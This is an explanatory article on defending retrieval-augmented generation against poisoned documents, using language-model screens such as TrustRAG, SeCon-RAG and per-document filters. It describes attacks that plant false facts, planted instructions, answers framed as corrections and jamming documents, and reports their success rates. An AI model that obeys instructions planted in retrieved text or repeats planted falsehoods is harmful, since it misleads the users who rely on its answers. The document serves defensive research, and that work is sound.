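# Using language models to screen retrieved documents in retrieval-augmented generation

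## Poisoned documents and the job of a screening model

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches documents from a collection when a user asks a question and gives them to a language model to use in its answer. Without retrieval, a model has only its parametric knowledge, which is what it can state from training alone. That knowledge stops at a cutoff date and is sparser in specialised fields such as medicine. Where it is missing, the model may invent a fluent answer. Google's AI Overviews, Bing and Perplexity use RAG, as do many assistants that companies run to answer questions from their own files.

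An outsider who can place a document in the collection where the system will find it can influence the answer without changing the model. A document planted for this purpose is called a poisoned document. One family of defences uses a screening model, a language model that decides whether each retrieved document may be passed to the answering model, which writes the final answer. The same model can do both the screening and the answering.

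### From the collection to the answer

Before any question arrives, the operator cuts the source material into passages, and an encoder, a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers, computes a vector for each one. When a question q arrives, the encoder computes a vector for it too. The retriever then scores every document d in the collection D by its similarity to the question, sim(E(q), E(d)), where E is the encoder and sim is usually the dot product of the two vectors or the cosine of the angle between them. The k documents with the highest scores form the retrieved set, R(q, D). Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, write the last step as y = F(q, R(q, D), P), where the answering model F takes the question, the retrieved set and an instruction prompt P, and produces the answer y.

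The retriever selects a small number of passages, k, from a collection of millions. Much of this research uses Natural Questions, a test set of real Google searches that comes with 2,681,468 passages from Wikipedia. A typical experiment fetches five of them for each question.

The similarity score does not measure truth, so a passage with the wrong date for a battle can score as high for a question about that battle as a passage with the right date. The prompt doesn't include an instruction to be cautious either. The one printed in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) instructs the model to answer from the supplied contexts and leave out any explanation.

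*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) sorts published defences by the stage at which they act: some clean the collection offline, some change how the retriever ranks documents, some filter the retrieved set before the answering model reads it, some change how the answering model handles what it reads, and some inspect the finished answer. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified 135 studies and counted 42 attack papers that start by planting content in the collection, but only 4 defence papers whose main control is applied there.

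A screening model usually works between the retriever and the answering model. At that point the system has the question, so the model can check just the claim that matters, and it has k documents to read instead of millions. The check can still be slow. Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, built a filter for this position that handles 50 documents per question, and its language-model check added roughly 16 to 19 seconds to each answer. Screening can also have more than two outcomes. The gate that Kumar and Sahaym describe can pass, escalate or block a document, and only passed documents reach the prompt.

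### What the attacker can and cannot do

The usual threat model lets the attacker only add text. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) writes the poisoned collection as D′ = D ∪ D_poi, the original documents together with the planted ones; the retriever and the answering model are unchanged. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) say an attacker could plant documents in practice by editing Wikipedia, hosting web pages that a crawler will collect, or, for a company's private collection, getting help from an insider. They cite an estimate, which its makers considered conservative, that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents.

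Studies make different assumptions about what the attacker knows. In PoisonedRAG, the attacker cannot read the collection or query the answering model, and may or may not know the retriever. Kumar and Sahaym assume an attacker who knows the screening algorithm and its thresholds, and who can use the system as an ordinary user to find out whether a given document got through. These assumptions affect how well a defence appears to work. With the language-model check switched off, the filter of Munir and colleagues let the attack succeed on 3% of Natural Questions targets when the attacker was unaware of the filter, and on 32% when the attacker knew its general design. Switching the check on reduced the 32% to 15%.

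In early 2026 the BBC's Thomas Germain tried the simplest version of this attack on live products. He spent 20 minutes writing a page on his own website that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs, citing a championship that does not exist. ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search tools then repeated the claim, according to SoylentNews' *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, a repost of his article. The News International's *You can easily trick AI into spreading lies, experts warn* reports that this took less than 24 hours. The claim was easy to plant because no other page was likely to contradict it.

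In a large collection, a planted document must meet two conditions to work. Zou and colleagues call them the retrieval condition (the document must be among the k that the retriever returns) and the generation condition (once retrieved, it must lead the answering model to the attacker's answer). Their comparisons show that neither is enough alone. Strings of random characters tuned to match questions filled 99% of the retrieved places on Natural Questions but produced the attacker's answer only 1% of the time, because they contained no claims. Text tuned to steer the model's output but not to match any question was never retrieved, and the attacker's answer appeared 2% of the time.

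Passages that met both conditions succeeded far more often. With five planted per question, the PoisonedRAG attack produced the attacker's chosen answer for 97% of target questions on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents, and 91% on MS-MARCO, a set of Bing searches. The standard citation for the problem became a success rate of about 90% with five passages.

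The figure was measured with PaLM 2 as the answering model, which has since been withdrawn. When Zhang and colleagues ran the original code with GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded on 62% of Natural Questions targets, and the rate ranged from 54% to 76% across ten models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. The rate also depends on what else the collection holds. Adding five more correct passages per question cut the 62% to 11%, and adding thirty cut it to 3%. These results somewhat overstate the protection, because the researchers generated the extra passages for the purpose and worded them to match the target questions closely, and few real collections hold thirty near-perfect answers to an obscure question. The attack still worked in 2026, when Munir and colleagues measured success rates of 67%, 87% and 64% on the same three sets, using the older GPT-3.5-turbo as the answering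 model.

### Planted instructions and planted facts

A poisoned document can work in two ways. It can contain an instruction for the model to give a certain answer or refuse to answer, or it can state something false.

The first is indirect prompt injection, called indirect because the attacker's instruction comes from a retrieved document, not from the person typing the question. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) points out that checks on the user's message never see the instruction, and that a single document reaches every user whose question retrieves it. Zou and colleagues found instructions less effective than false facts on Natural Questions (62% for instructions, 97% for false facts), but Zhang and colleagues found the reverse with a newer model (94% for instructions, 62% for false facts).

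A screening model needs less knowledge to detect a planted instruction than a false fact. A sentence telling a machine what to output is out of place in an article about trams, and a reader who knows nothing about trams can see that. A false date looks just like a true one, so detecting it requires knowledge of the subject. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) tested a small model trained to spot instructions that conflict with the user's question. The model caught 0.7% of PoisonedRAG passages, down from 14.3% before that training. The earlier detections apparently came from a general tendency to flag odd text, which the training removed. One of the passages, written in good plain English, simply gave the wrong number of episodes for the fourth season of a television show.

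Checking a passage's fluency does little to help detect poisoned documents. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, and garbled text scores high. Kumar and Sahaym set a perplexity threshold using the small model GPT-2, and it missed all of the original PoisonedRAG passages on Natural Questions. Other filters do catch such passages, but sometimes through an accidental feature of how the test set was made. To detect that the passages are false, a screen needs some knowledge of the world, either its own or from another source.

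### One question, five documents

In an invented example, a user asks what year the town of Velmere opened its tramway. The true answer is 1904. The retriever returns five documents: an encyclopedia entry, a page from the transport museum, a digitised newspaper report of the first run, a council history that mentions the opening in passing, and a hobbyist's page, planted by an attacker, that gives the opening year as 1921.

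Without a screen, all five documents go into the prompt. The answering model may then give the false date instead of the one in the other four documents, particularly if the false page is the most direct and the others mention the date partway through a long paragraph. A screening model judges each document first, and there are four possible outcomes.

| | The screen blocks it | The screen passes it |
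|---|---|---|
| Poisoned document (1921) | Poison blocked | Poison passed |
| Sound document (1904) | Sound document lost | Sound document kept |

The miss rate is the fraction of the poisoned documents examined that the screen passes, and the false-positive rate is the fraction of the sound documents examined that it blocks. Suppose a tester runs a hundred questions like the one about Velmere, so that the screen reads 100 poisoned and 400 sound documents. If it passes 20 of the poisoned documents and blocks 40 of the sound ones, its miss rate is 20% and its false-positive rate is 10%. With most screens, moving the blocking threshold can lower one rate but raises the other.

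The false-positive rate may matter more in daily use than in a test, because poisoned documents are rare in practice. If one fetched document in a thousand is poisoned, a screen with a 5% false-positive rate wrongly rejects about fifty sound documents for each poisoned one it checks. Kumar and Sahaym found that 12 of 21 published evaluations gave no false-positive rate at the threshold the defence used.

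The other measures count questions instead of documents. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. It can't be calculated from the miss rate alone, because the answering model may not follow a false page that passes the screen. If the model in the example follows the false page in half of the 20 cases where it gets through, and never gives the attacker's answer otherwise, the ASR is 10%. Researchers have used different methods to judge whether a reply gives the attacker's answer. Zou and colleagues searched the reply for the attacker's phrase, and the results mostly came within about five points of a check by hand. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

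Clean accuracy is the share of questions that the system answers correctly when no document is poisoned. Without a screen, it was 70%, 80% and 83% on the three PoisonedRAG test sets. Measuring it again with the screen running shows the harm done when the screen removes sound documents. Closed-book accuracy is the share that the model answers correctly without any documents. The difference between clean and closed-book accuracy shows how much retrieval helps on a given set of questions.

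A low ASR means little without these other measures. A screen that blocked every document would have a miss rate of zero but would reduce the system to its closed-book accuracy, so retrieval would add nothing. Munir and colleagues saw something close to this with RobustRAG, a defence that answers from each document separately and then combines the answers. They ran a simplified version at a strict setting, which held the ASR on HotpotQA to 1% but answered only 5% of the questions correctly. Munir and colleagues attribute this result to the setting rather than the method.

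The Velmere case is also easier to defend against than the standard test, because the attacker controls only one document in five. In the original PoisonedRAG experiments, the attacker planted five passages and the retriever fetched five, so about 96% of what the answering model read on Natural Questions was false. A perfect screen would have left the model with almost no retrieved text.

### Memory as referee

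To decide between 1904 and 1921, the screening model needs something to compare the document against, and in many designs it uses its own parametric knowledge. The check in TRIS, for instance, has a model answer the question without documents and then drops passages that strongly contradict that answer. But operators added retrieval because the model's knowledge was outdated or incomplete, so the model may be unable to judge the documents retrieved to fill those gaps.

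Screening is worth trying because poisoning also succeeds on questions the model could have answered correctly without retrieval, as Munir and colleagues note. For those questions, the screen only has to check the documents against what the model already knows. If the model recalls that Velmere's trams started in 1904, the hobbyist's page stands out at once.

If the model recalls nothing about Velmere, all five pages look alike to it, and people build RAG systems for questions the model can't answer from memory. Germain notes that some of the products he misled search the web when they lack the details needed to answer a question, and experts told him that they are easier to mislead then. The result is worse if an error in the training data leads the model to recall 1921, because a screen that relied on that memory would block the four sound documents and pass the planted one. Even a correct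 memory may not produce consistent verdicts. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models as both tools and targets of misinformation, reports that models used as fact-checkers can become unstable when a judgement requires them to resolve a conflict with what they learned in training.

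## How a model checks a document against its own knowledge

Whether a screening model uses its own knowledge depends mostly on the input the system gives it. In some designs, the model reads one document and returns a verdict. In others, it first generates text from its own knowledge, then compares the retrieved documents with that text. A more recent design splits each document into parts and checks each part separately.

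### A verdict on each document

The simplest screen is a classifier. Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested one in *CamoDocs*, among seven defences against a new poisoning attack. Their system retrieves five documents and sends each one separately, with the user's question, to gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a safety-tuned model from OpenAI. The prompt tells the model to reject a document that doesn't help answer the question, or that contains contradictory statements, suspicious instructions, or text that someone appears to have inserted to manipulate the answer. The model replies ACCEPT or REJECT. The system drops the rejected documents and gives the rest to a different model, which answers the question.

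This prompt doesn't instruct the model to check whether the document is true or to recall the answer, though the model may still use its own knowledge when deciding whether a passage looks manipulative. For example, the model would probably accept the hobbyist's page that gives 1921 as the opening year of Velmere's tramway, because the page is about the right subject, doesn't contradict itself and contains no instructions. Each call also covers only one document, so the model can't compare 1921 with the 1904 given in the other four pages.

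In *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) also have a model read documents one at a time, but only after a user has reported a wrong answer. Their system, RAGForensics, retrieves the top K documents for the question again. For each one, a model receives the question, the document and the wrong answer, and decides whether the document is responsible for that answer. If the reply contains the label "Yes", the system removes the document from the collection. It then retrieves again, because other planted documents may move into the top K, and stops once the model has cleared K documents.

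The goal is to find a set of documents D_p whose removal makes the reported errors go away. With Q as the set of reported questions, tᵢ as the wrong answer reported for question qᵢ, and R and F as the retriever and the answering model, the system tries to minimise

(1/|Q|) · Σᵢ I[ F(qᵢ, R(qᵢ, D ∖ D_p)) matches tᵢ ],

where I is 1 when the new answer still matches the wrong one and 0 otherwise. Deleting the whole collection would score well on this measure, so the formula alone doesn't protect sound documents. That protection has to come from the individual verdicts. The search proceeds by retrieval because the operator often can't see inside the retriever or the model, which rules out methods based on gradients. Reading the entire collection would cost too much and would produce more false positives.

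The RAGForensics prompt tells the model to disregard its background knowledge. In the Velmere case, a user reports 1921 as wrong, and the model only has to work out which of the five pages leads to that answer, which it could do without ever having heard of Velmere. The knowledge comes from the user, who has to receive the false answer and recognise it, so the system can't protect the first people who ask. The method also depends on the report being right. If someone wrongly reported 1904 as an error, the same procedure would presumably point to the four sound pages. Zhang and colleagues say that RAGForensics can distinguish poisoning from wrong answers caused by the answering model's own mistakes.

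### Writing from memory first

To compare a document with its own knowledge, a model needs that knowledge in a comparable form. Astute RAG, a 2024 design by Fei Wang and colleagues, has the model write a passage stating what it knows about the question. According to *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the model then merges this passage with the retrieved documents over repeated rounds and answers from the merged text. Wang and colleagues designed the method to deal with poor retrieval more than with attackers. They estimate that roughly 70% of retrieved documents don't directly contain the true answer.

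TrustRAG adapts this idea to poisoning and adds an earlier stage that doesn't use the model's own knowledge. This first stage turns the retrieved documents into vectors and sorts them into two groups with K-means, a standard clustering method. When an attacker generates several passages for one question, they tend to resemble each other, so the system discards a group whose members are too alike in meaning and wording. If the attacker plants only one document, there are no near-copies to detect. The first stage is then meant to keep every document, to avoid discarding sound ones, and the second stage has to find the false one.

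The second stage has three steps, each a separate call to the answering model.

1. **Writing from memory.** The model sees only the question and writes an internal passage of fewer than 50 words. If it is unsure, it should write "I don't know". It writes a single passage at temperature 0, a setting that removes random variation from the wording. Earlier designs generated several varied passages, which Zhou and colleagues thought would encourage invention.

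2. **Consolidating.** The model receives the internal passage and all the remaining documents in one prompt, and writes a combined account. It should leave out documents that give a specific answer without context or appear to dictate what to say. It should also leave out irrelevant or conflicting documents and give priority to the most consistent information.

3. **Self-assessing.** The model receives the question, the combined account under the label "external information", and the internal passage under the label "your own knowledge". The prompt warns that the external information may not be trustworthy. The model then gives the best answer it can.

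In this procedure, the same model screens the documents and answers the question. A document loses its influence when the model leaves its content out of the combined account, without labeling it ACCEPT or REJECT.

In the Velmere example, the clustering stage keeps all five pages, since only one of them is false. The model then reads only the question and writes, "Velmere's tramway opened in 1904." In the second step, it compares this internal passage with the five pages. The encyclopedia entry, the museum page, the newspaper report and the council history agree with the passage, and the hobbyist's page conflicts with it. The model leaves out 1921 and writes a short account giving 1904 as the opening year. In the third step, this account matches the internal passage, and the user gets the right year.

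The model's memory and the agreement among the four sound pages both counted against 1921 here. If the model had written "I don't know" in the first step, the consistency rule would still have favoured 1904, by four pages to one. Memory becomes decisive when the other retrieved pages don't address the question, as in one of Zhou and colleagues' worked cases.

In that case, the question was how many seasons the television series *The O.C.* had. An attacker had planted two documents with the answer five, and the clustering stage removed both. Of the three remaining documents, one mentioned a catchphrase from the series and two were about pepper spray, whose active ingredient is also called OC. The model's internal passage correctly gave the answer as four. During consolidation, the model set aside all three documents as irrelevant and copied its own passage word for word as the combined account.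 It then judged this "external information" to be trustworthy, partly because it was consistent with its own knowledge. This agreement added no evidence because the model had compared its passage with itself, and it would have found the same agreement if the passage had given the answer as five.

In a second case, the comparison resolved a real conflict between documents. The user asked where the San Jose Sharks, an ice hockey team, play their home games. A planted document named Levi's Stadium, while a sound document and the internal passage both named the SAP Center. The model excluded the planted document because Levi's Stadium "is not the correct home stadium", a judgement it made from memory. Its final answer also gave the arena's street address and its 17,562 seats. Neither detail was in the retrieved documents, so a user could not have checked them there. The internal passage can therefore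 add claims to an answer as well as help remove them. Because it is used in both the second and third steps, any favour the model shows to its own writing can affect the answer twice.

### Comparing a document part by part

In *SeCon-RAG*, Si, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sought a finer comparison because filters that discard whole groups of documents lose useful text along with harmful text. In their system, a language model reduces each document d to a triple (E_d, I_d, R_d), where E_d is the set of entities the document mentions, I_d is its intent, or purpose, and R_d is the set of relations between the entities. For the museum's page on Velmere, the entities would include the town, the tramway and 1904, the intent would be to inform readers about local transport history, and one relation would be "tramway, opened in, 1904".

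SeCon-RAG uses these triples twice. Before retrieval, it turns each document's entities and relations into a graph, and a model scores how closely that graph resembles the graphs of a few hand-checked documents. It removes a document only if both this test and a clustering test flag it. (In the paper's text, the clustering test flags tightly grouped documents, but the printed formula flags loosely grouped ones.) Si and colleagues expect sound documents to give dense, well-connected graphs and planted ones to contain isolated claims. That may hold for a false sentence dropped into unrelated text, but a page that retold the tramway's real history and changed only the year would have the same graph as a sound page except for one node.

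The check against the model's knowledge comes after retrieval, in a step called conflict-aware filtering. The system extracts a triple from each retrieved document, and each part supports a different test:

- The entities show whether the document's facts fit the model's internal knowledge.
- The intent shows whether the document addresses the question.
- The relations show whether the document is coherent with the other retrieved documents or contradicts them.

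A model reads the retrieved documents and decides which information is reliable, and the system removes the rest before the answering model writes the answer. This step is also meant to filter out documents that were written in good faith but are irrelevant or inconsistent, since these can mislead the answering model too.

The hobbyist's page would pass the intent test because it addresses the question. It would fail the relations test because "opened in 1921" contradicts "opened in 1904" in four other pages. It would fail the entity test only if the model remembered the date. Only the entity test needs parametric knowledge, whereas TrustRAG combines memory and agreement between documents in a single prompt. Separating the tests makes it easier to see why the system dropped a document, but it also adds a point of failure, because the later tests can only use what the model extracted.

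### What the knowledge stage adds

Zhou and colleagues measured each stage of TrustRAG separately, so we can estimate how much of the protection comes from the model's knowledge. The table gives their results for Mistral-Nemo-12B, an open-weight model with 12 billion parameters. For each question, the attacker planted one PoisonedRAG document, and the retriever fetched five documents in total.

| | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
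|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book accuracy | 57% | 70% | 70% |
| Clean accuracy, no defence | 78% | 69% | 82% |
| ASR, no defence | 68% | 51% | 43% |
| ASR, clustering only | 54% | 40% | 44% |
| ASR, both stages | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Accuracy under attack, no defence | 28% | 42% | 52% |
| Accuracy under attack, both stages | 74% | 67% | 84% |

On HotpotQA, clustering alone lowered the ASR from 68% to 54%, and adding the knowledge stage lowered it to 13%. Zhou and colleagues also ran the knowledge stage without clustering, which lowered the ASR to 16%. Nearly all of the reduction therefore came from the knowledge stage, at least with this model and a single planted document.

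Clustering mattered more with Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller open-weight model. Removing the clustering stage raised the single-document ASR from 18% to 34% on HotpotQA and from 9% to 18% on Natural Questions, while the ASR on MS-MARCO stayed at 11%. The increases are odd because clustering is supposed to leave a lone planted document in place. Each test set contains only about a hundred questions, so some of the difference may be chance.

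The knowledge stage also compares documents with each other, so its effect is not all due to the model's memory. Another test with Llama-3.1-8B measured the two effects separately. On Natural Questions, the ASR was 50% with clustering alone, 34% when the model consolidated the documents without an internal passage, and 9% with the passage included. The corresponding figures were 47%, 32% and 18% on HotpotQA, and 47%, 35% and 11% on MS-MARCO. Comparing the documents lowered the ASR on all three sets, but adding the internal passage lowered it by more on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO.

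Results for Astute RAG, which also uses an internal passage, support the same reading. In Zhou and colleagues' runs with Mistral-Nemo-12B, its ASR with one planted document per question was 10% on Natural Questions, 16% on MS-MARCO and 24% on HotpotQA. These rates rose to 46%, 59% and 61% when the attacker planted five documents per question. TrustRAG stayed at 4% or below in the five-document test, mostly because of its clustering stage. When Zhou and colleagues switched clustering off and used Llama-3.1-8B, going from one planted document to five raised TrustRAG's ASR from 18% to 39% on Natural Questions and from 11% to 47% on MS-MARCO. One internal passage has less effect when most of the other texts in the prompt contradict it. How reliably clustering can prevent this depends on how similar the planted documents are to each other, and researchers disagree about whether the usual test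 documents are realistic in that respect.

On Natural Questions, TrustRAG answered 67% of the questions correctly under attack, while Mistral-Nemo-12B answered 70% correctly with no documents. That difference is about three questions, so it doesn't show that the documents did harm. But retrieval wasn't helping even before the attack, since clean accuracy without a defence was 69%. An operator with these questions and this model could have switched retrieval off without losing accuracy, and the attacker could not have used documents to change the answers. A screen that discards every document and lets the model answer from memory could therefore score as well on this test as one that carefully keeps the sound documents.

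HotpotQA is more informative because the model's accuracy rose from 57% closed-book to 74% with TrustRAG under attack, so the system must have used some of the retrieved text. On MS-MARCO the gain over closed-book accuracy was 14 points. The result for Natural Questions also varies with the model. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 70% closed-book to 82% with TrustRAG under attack, and GPT-4o rose from 76% to 83%. Both models also beat their scores with ordinary retrieval and no attacker, which were 71% and 76%, so memory and documents seem to have supplied answers to partly different questions.

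If the knowledge stage relies on memory, models that remember more should be harder to mislead. Zhou and colleagues tested four Llama models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. On MS-MARCO, the single-document ASR fell as model size increased, from 26% to 20%, 11% and 9%. The trend was less regular on HotpotQA, where the ASR was 23%, 28%, 18% and 15%. Larger models also follow long instructions better, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the effect of knowing more facts.

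TrustRAG also helped on RedditQA, which pairs questions with Reddit posts that contain ordinary factual errors rather than text written for a poisoning experiment. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 27% to 72% and reduced the share of answers that repeated the error from 44% to 12%. It also resisted jamming, in which an attacker plants a document to make the system refuse to answer. On Natural Questions, jamming succeeded for 20% to 23% of questions without a defence, depending on which refusal the attacker wanted, and for at most 2% with TrustRAG.

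TrustRAG's knowledge stage takes three model calls, however many documents the retriever returns. Screening each document separately takes five calls for five documents, although a system can run them at the same time. Answering with TrustRAG took slightly more than twice as long as answering without a defence.

### Judging legitimacy and comparing answers

The per-document filter was much less effective against false facts than against planted instructions. On HotpotQA questions with Qwen3-8B as the answering model, Jung and colleagues measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 61% for PoisonedRAG passages after filtering, compared with 27.6% for planted instructions. The PoisonedRAG rate was similar with two commercial answering models, at 63% with GPT-5.4-mini and 65% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

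Jung and colleagues don't give the rate without any defence, which is needed to judge how much the filter achieved. The nearest substitute is the rate with a perplexity filter, which they ran on HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B. They set its threshold at the highest perplexity among the sound documents, so it let nearly all fluent text through. A second weak defence, which only rephrases the user's question, gave almost the same rates. This suggests that both are close to the rates for an unprotected system. The table compares the perplexity filter with the per-document filter and TrustRAG, using the same questions and answering model.

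| Planted text | Documents planted per question | ASR, weak perplexity filter | ASR, per-document filter | ASR, TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False facts (PoisonedRAG) | 10 | 65.1% | 60.0% | 8.2% |
| False answer presented as an update (CorruptRAG) | 1 | 85.5% | 71.0% | 30.0% |
| Planted instructions | 1 | 63.7% | 31.4% | 7.9% |

On this estimate, the per-document filter cut the ASR of planted instructions by about half and that of PoisonedRAG by only about five points. This is not a fair comparison, because PoisonedRAG planted ten documents and the instruction attack planted one. A filter that judges documents separately has to catch every planted document that is retrieved. If it missed 20% of them, independently of each other, and the retriever returned five, at least one would get through for 67% of questions (1 − 0.8⁵). CorruptRAG is a better comparison because it also plants a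 single document, which presents a false answer as a recent correction. The filter reduced its ASR by about 14 points, compared with 32 for a single planted instruction. The number of documents therefore explains part of the gap between PoisonedRAG and planted instructions, but the filter was also worse at catching false claims than at catching instructions.

Jung and colleagues attribute the filter's success against instructions to the fact that an explicit instruction makes a document easy to recognize as suspect. A well-written false date doesn't have this effect, and even if the date contradicts the model's own knowledge, the model has no reason to use that knowledge when the prompt is only about legitimacy.

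A model can check retrieved documents against its own knowledge by answering the question before it reads them, then comparing its answer with their claims. With both in the prompt, the model can look for a conflict between two short texts, which is easier than noticing an error in a single text that reads well. This method makes different mistakes with sound documents than a check for legitimacy does. A true report that contradicts the model's memory might fail the comparison but would pass the legitimacy check, which might instead reject a correct page because its language is clumsy or commanding.

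TrustRAG's advantage comes from both comparison and a legitimacy check in its consolidation prompt. Under this check, the model should leave out text that dictates a response or gives a specific answer without context. A CorruptRAG document fits that description fairly well because it is little more than a bare assertion. Clustering also helps when the attacker plants many documents. When Jung and colleagues planted ten CorruptRAG documents per question instead of one, TrustRAG's ASR fell from 30% to 8.3% because the first stage could remove the group of near-identical texts. The single-document results therefore better reflect how well the knowledge stage works. With one planted document, CorruptRAG still succeeded for 30% of HotpotQA questions with Llama-3.1-8B, a model that answered about 37% of them correctly without documents.

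## What happens when the model does not know the answer

Without retrieved documents, Llama-3.1-8B fails to answer about 63% of HotpotQA questions correctly. On those questions, its internal passage is either false or empty, so comparing the retrieved documents with that passage can't show which documents are true. The resulting errors depend on whether the passage is false or empty.

### Known, misremembered and unknown answers

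Suppose a screen's only rule is to reject any document that contradicts the model's own answer. Suppose also that the model's answer is right for 60% of the questions and wrong for 25%, and that it has no answer for the other 15%. For each question, the screen receives one true document and one poisoned document.

The screen blocks any page that contradicts the model's own answer. For example, Velmere's tramway opened in 1904, and one retrieved page gives that date while another gives 1921. If the model's answer is 1904, the screen passes the correct page and blocks the other. If the model's answer is 1911, the screen blocks both. If the model has no answer, neither page contradicts it, so the rule gives no verdict and the designer has to choose a default.

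| | Share of questions | True document | Poisoned document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model knows the answer | 60% | Passes | Blocked |
| Model believes a wrong answer | 25% | Blocked | Blocked, unless it repeats the model's error |
| Model has no answer | 15% | Depends on the default | Depends on the default |

If the default is to pass documents, the screen wrongly rejects 25% of the true documents and misses 15% of the poisoned ones. If the default is to block them, it rejects 40% of the true documents and misses none of the poisoned ones.

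These figures assume that the attacker never picks the wrong answer that the model already believes. To allow for such matches, let b be the share of questions on which the model believes a wrong answer, and m the fraction of those on which the attacker's answer matches the model's. Let u be the share on which it has no answer, and p the fraction of those cases that the screen passes. Then

false-positive rate = b + (1 − p)u

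miss rate = bm + pu

The two error rates add up to b(1 + m) + u, which doesn't depend on p. Changing the default therefore moves errors between true and poisoned documents without changing the total, which only better knowledge can lower. In the example, the total is 40% under either default. A screen that gave every document the same verdict, or a random one, would have a total of 100%.

For open-ended questions, m is probably small. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025) had GPT-3.5 Turbo make true sentences false by changing one phrase, such as by making a Scottish musician Irish. They then blanked out that phrase and had the model fill it in. When the model's answer was wrong, it matched the false phrase the model had written earlier about 3% of the time, compared with less than 1% by chance. At that rate, matches would add less than one percentage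 point to the miss rate in the example. An attacker who knew the model's errors could make m much larger.

The default for unknown cases also affects accuracy when nobody is attacking. Assume that the answering model uses a true document if it receives one and relies on memory otherwise. It would answer every question correctly without a screen, 75% correctly with a screen that passes unknown cases, and 60% correctly with a screen that blocks them. The 60% equals its closed-book accuracy, because every document that passes under the blocking default agrees with something the model already knew. Retrieval can then add a source or some detail, but no new correct answers.

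### The default a model brings with it

If a designer doesn't set a default for when the model doesn't know the answer, the system uses whichever one the model leans towards. Xiao, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 2,400 posts from the social network X for *XFACTA*, each with images and dated January 2024 or later. Half came from news organisations such as CNN and the BBC. The other half had been flagged as false by BBC-certified journalists or by Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections. The researchers then had three models judge 240 of the posts without outside evidence.

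| Model | Real posts judged fake | Fake posts judged real | Total of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49% | 9% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 35% | 57% |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 23% | 56% | 79% |

GPT-4o and Gemini were about equally accurate overall, at 71% and 72%, but if used as screens, GPT-4o would discard about half of the true material, while Gemini would let through about a third of the false material. According to Xiao and colleagues, GPT-4o tends to call a post fake when it has no evidence that the post is true, whereas Gemini and Qwen tend to accept a post unless the image and caption clearly disagree.

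GPT-4o's rejections seem to come largely from missing knowledge. Without evidence, it correctly classified 93.5% of the real claims and 90.3% of the fake ones in an older collection of fact-checked claims from Snopes and Reuters. On the newer posts, it still classified about 90% of the fakes correctly, but only 51% of the real posts. The two collections contain different kinds of claims, so the dates may not explain the whole difference. But when GPT-4o received web search results for the text of each new post, its accuracy on real posts rose to 97.5%, which suggests that most of its earlier rejections of real posts were due to a lack of support rather than how the posts were written.

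The test used only 120 real and 120 fake posts, and a post with a photograph differs from a passage in a company's files. A false post may also pair a true caption with a picture from another event, which a model can't detect from knowledge of the event alone.

### Events after the training cutoff

To see how a lack of knowledge affects a model, researchers need to know which answers it already had. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) checked this for each of 3,629 English questions about dated news events. They had Gemini 3 Flash write three passages per question: one supporting the right answer, one supporting a plausible false answer, and one without the answer. Each model answered first without a passage and then with each passage in turn. In the baseline prompt, the researchers warned the model that the passage might be wrong and told it to give the answer it believed correct if the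 passage contradicted that answer.

About half of the questions are about events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the reported training cutoffs of the five models that answered them. The rest are about events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the cutoffs of those five models and a sixth, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table shows how much the five models knew about the older events and how often they gave the planted answer after reading the false passage.

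| Model | Older questions it knew | Planted answer, older and known | Planted answer, older and not known | Planted answer, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | 63% | 92% | 93% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 53% | 70% | 93% | 89% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60% | 74% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78% | 33% | 76% | 92% |
| o4-mini | 62% | 22% | 54% | 81% |

Knowing the answer protected the models only partially, and how much it helped varied widely between them. On the newer events, the models answered between 1% and 10% of the questions correctly from memory, and most of them repeated nearly everything they read. Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeated the least, at 72%.

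The "not known" group combines wrong answers with refusals to answer, but the passages that lack the answer allow a rough estimate of each. Given such a passage about an older event, GPT-5.1 declined to answer 5% of the time. It knew 78% of the answers, so if it still got those right, it answered the remaining 17% or so wrongly. The same calculation for GPT-4.1-mini gives about 34% wrong answers and 6% refusals. Wrong answers outnumbered refusals for all five models except DeepSeek-V3. Some of these wrong answers may have been guesses prompted by the passage. If a screen treats a guess as the model's answer, it will block true documents that contradict the guess, just as it would for a firm belief.

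Lai and Huang also tested a prompt called Verify, which told the model to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, and to decline to answer if it wasn't. The next table gives the prompt's effect on the newer events, in percentage points relative to the baseline prompt.

| Model | Planted answers after a false passage | Right answers after a true passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −10.7 | −15.6 |
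| Llama 4 Maverick | −12.0 | −19.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −4.4 | −19.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | −0.7 | −8.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −0.1 | −4.2 |
| o4-mini | +13.7 | −2.5 |

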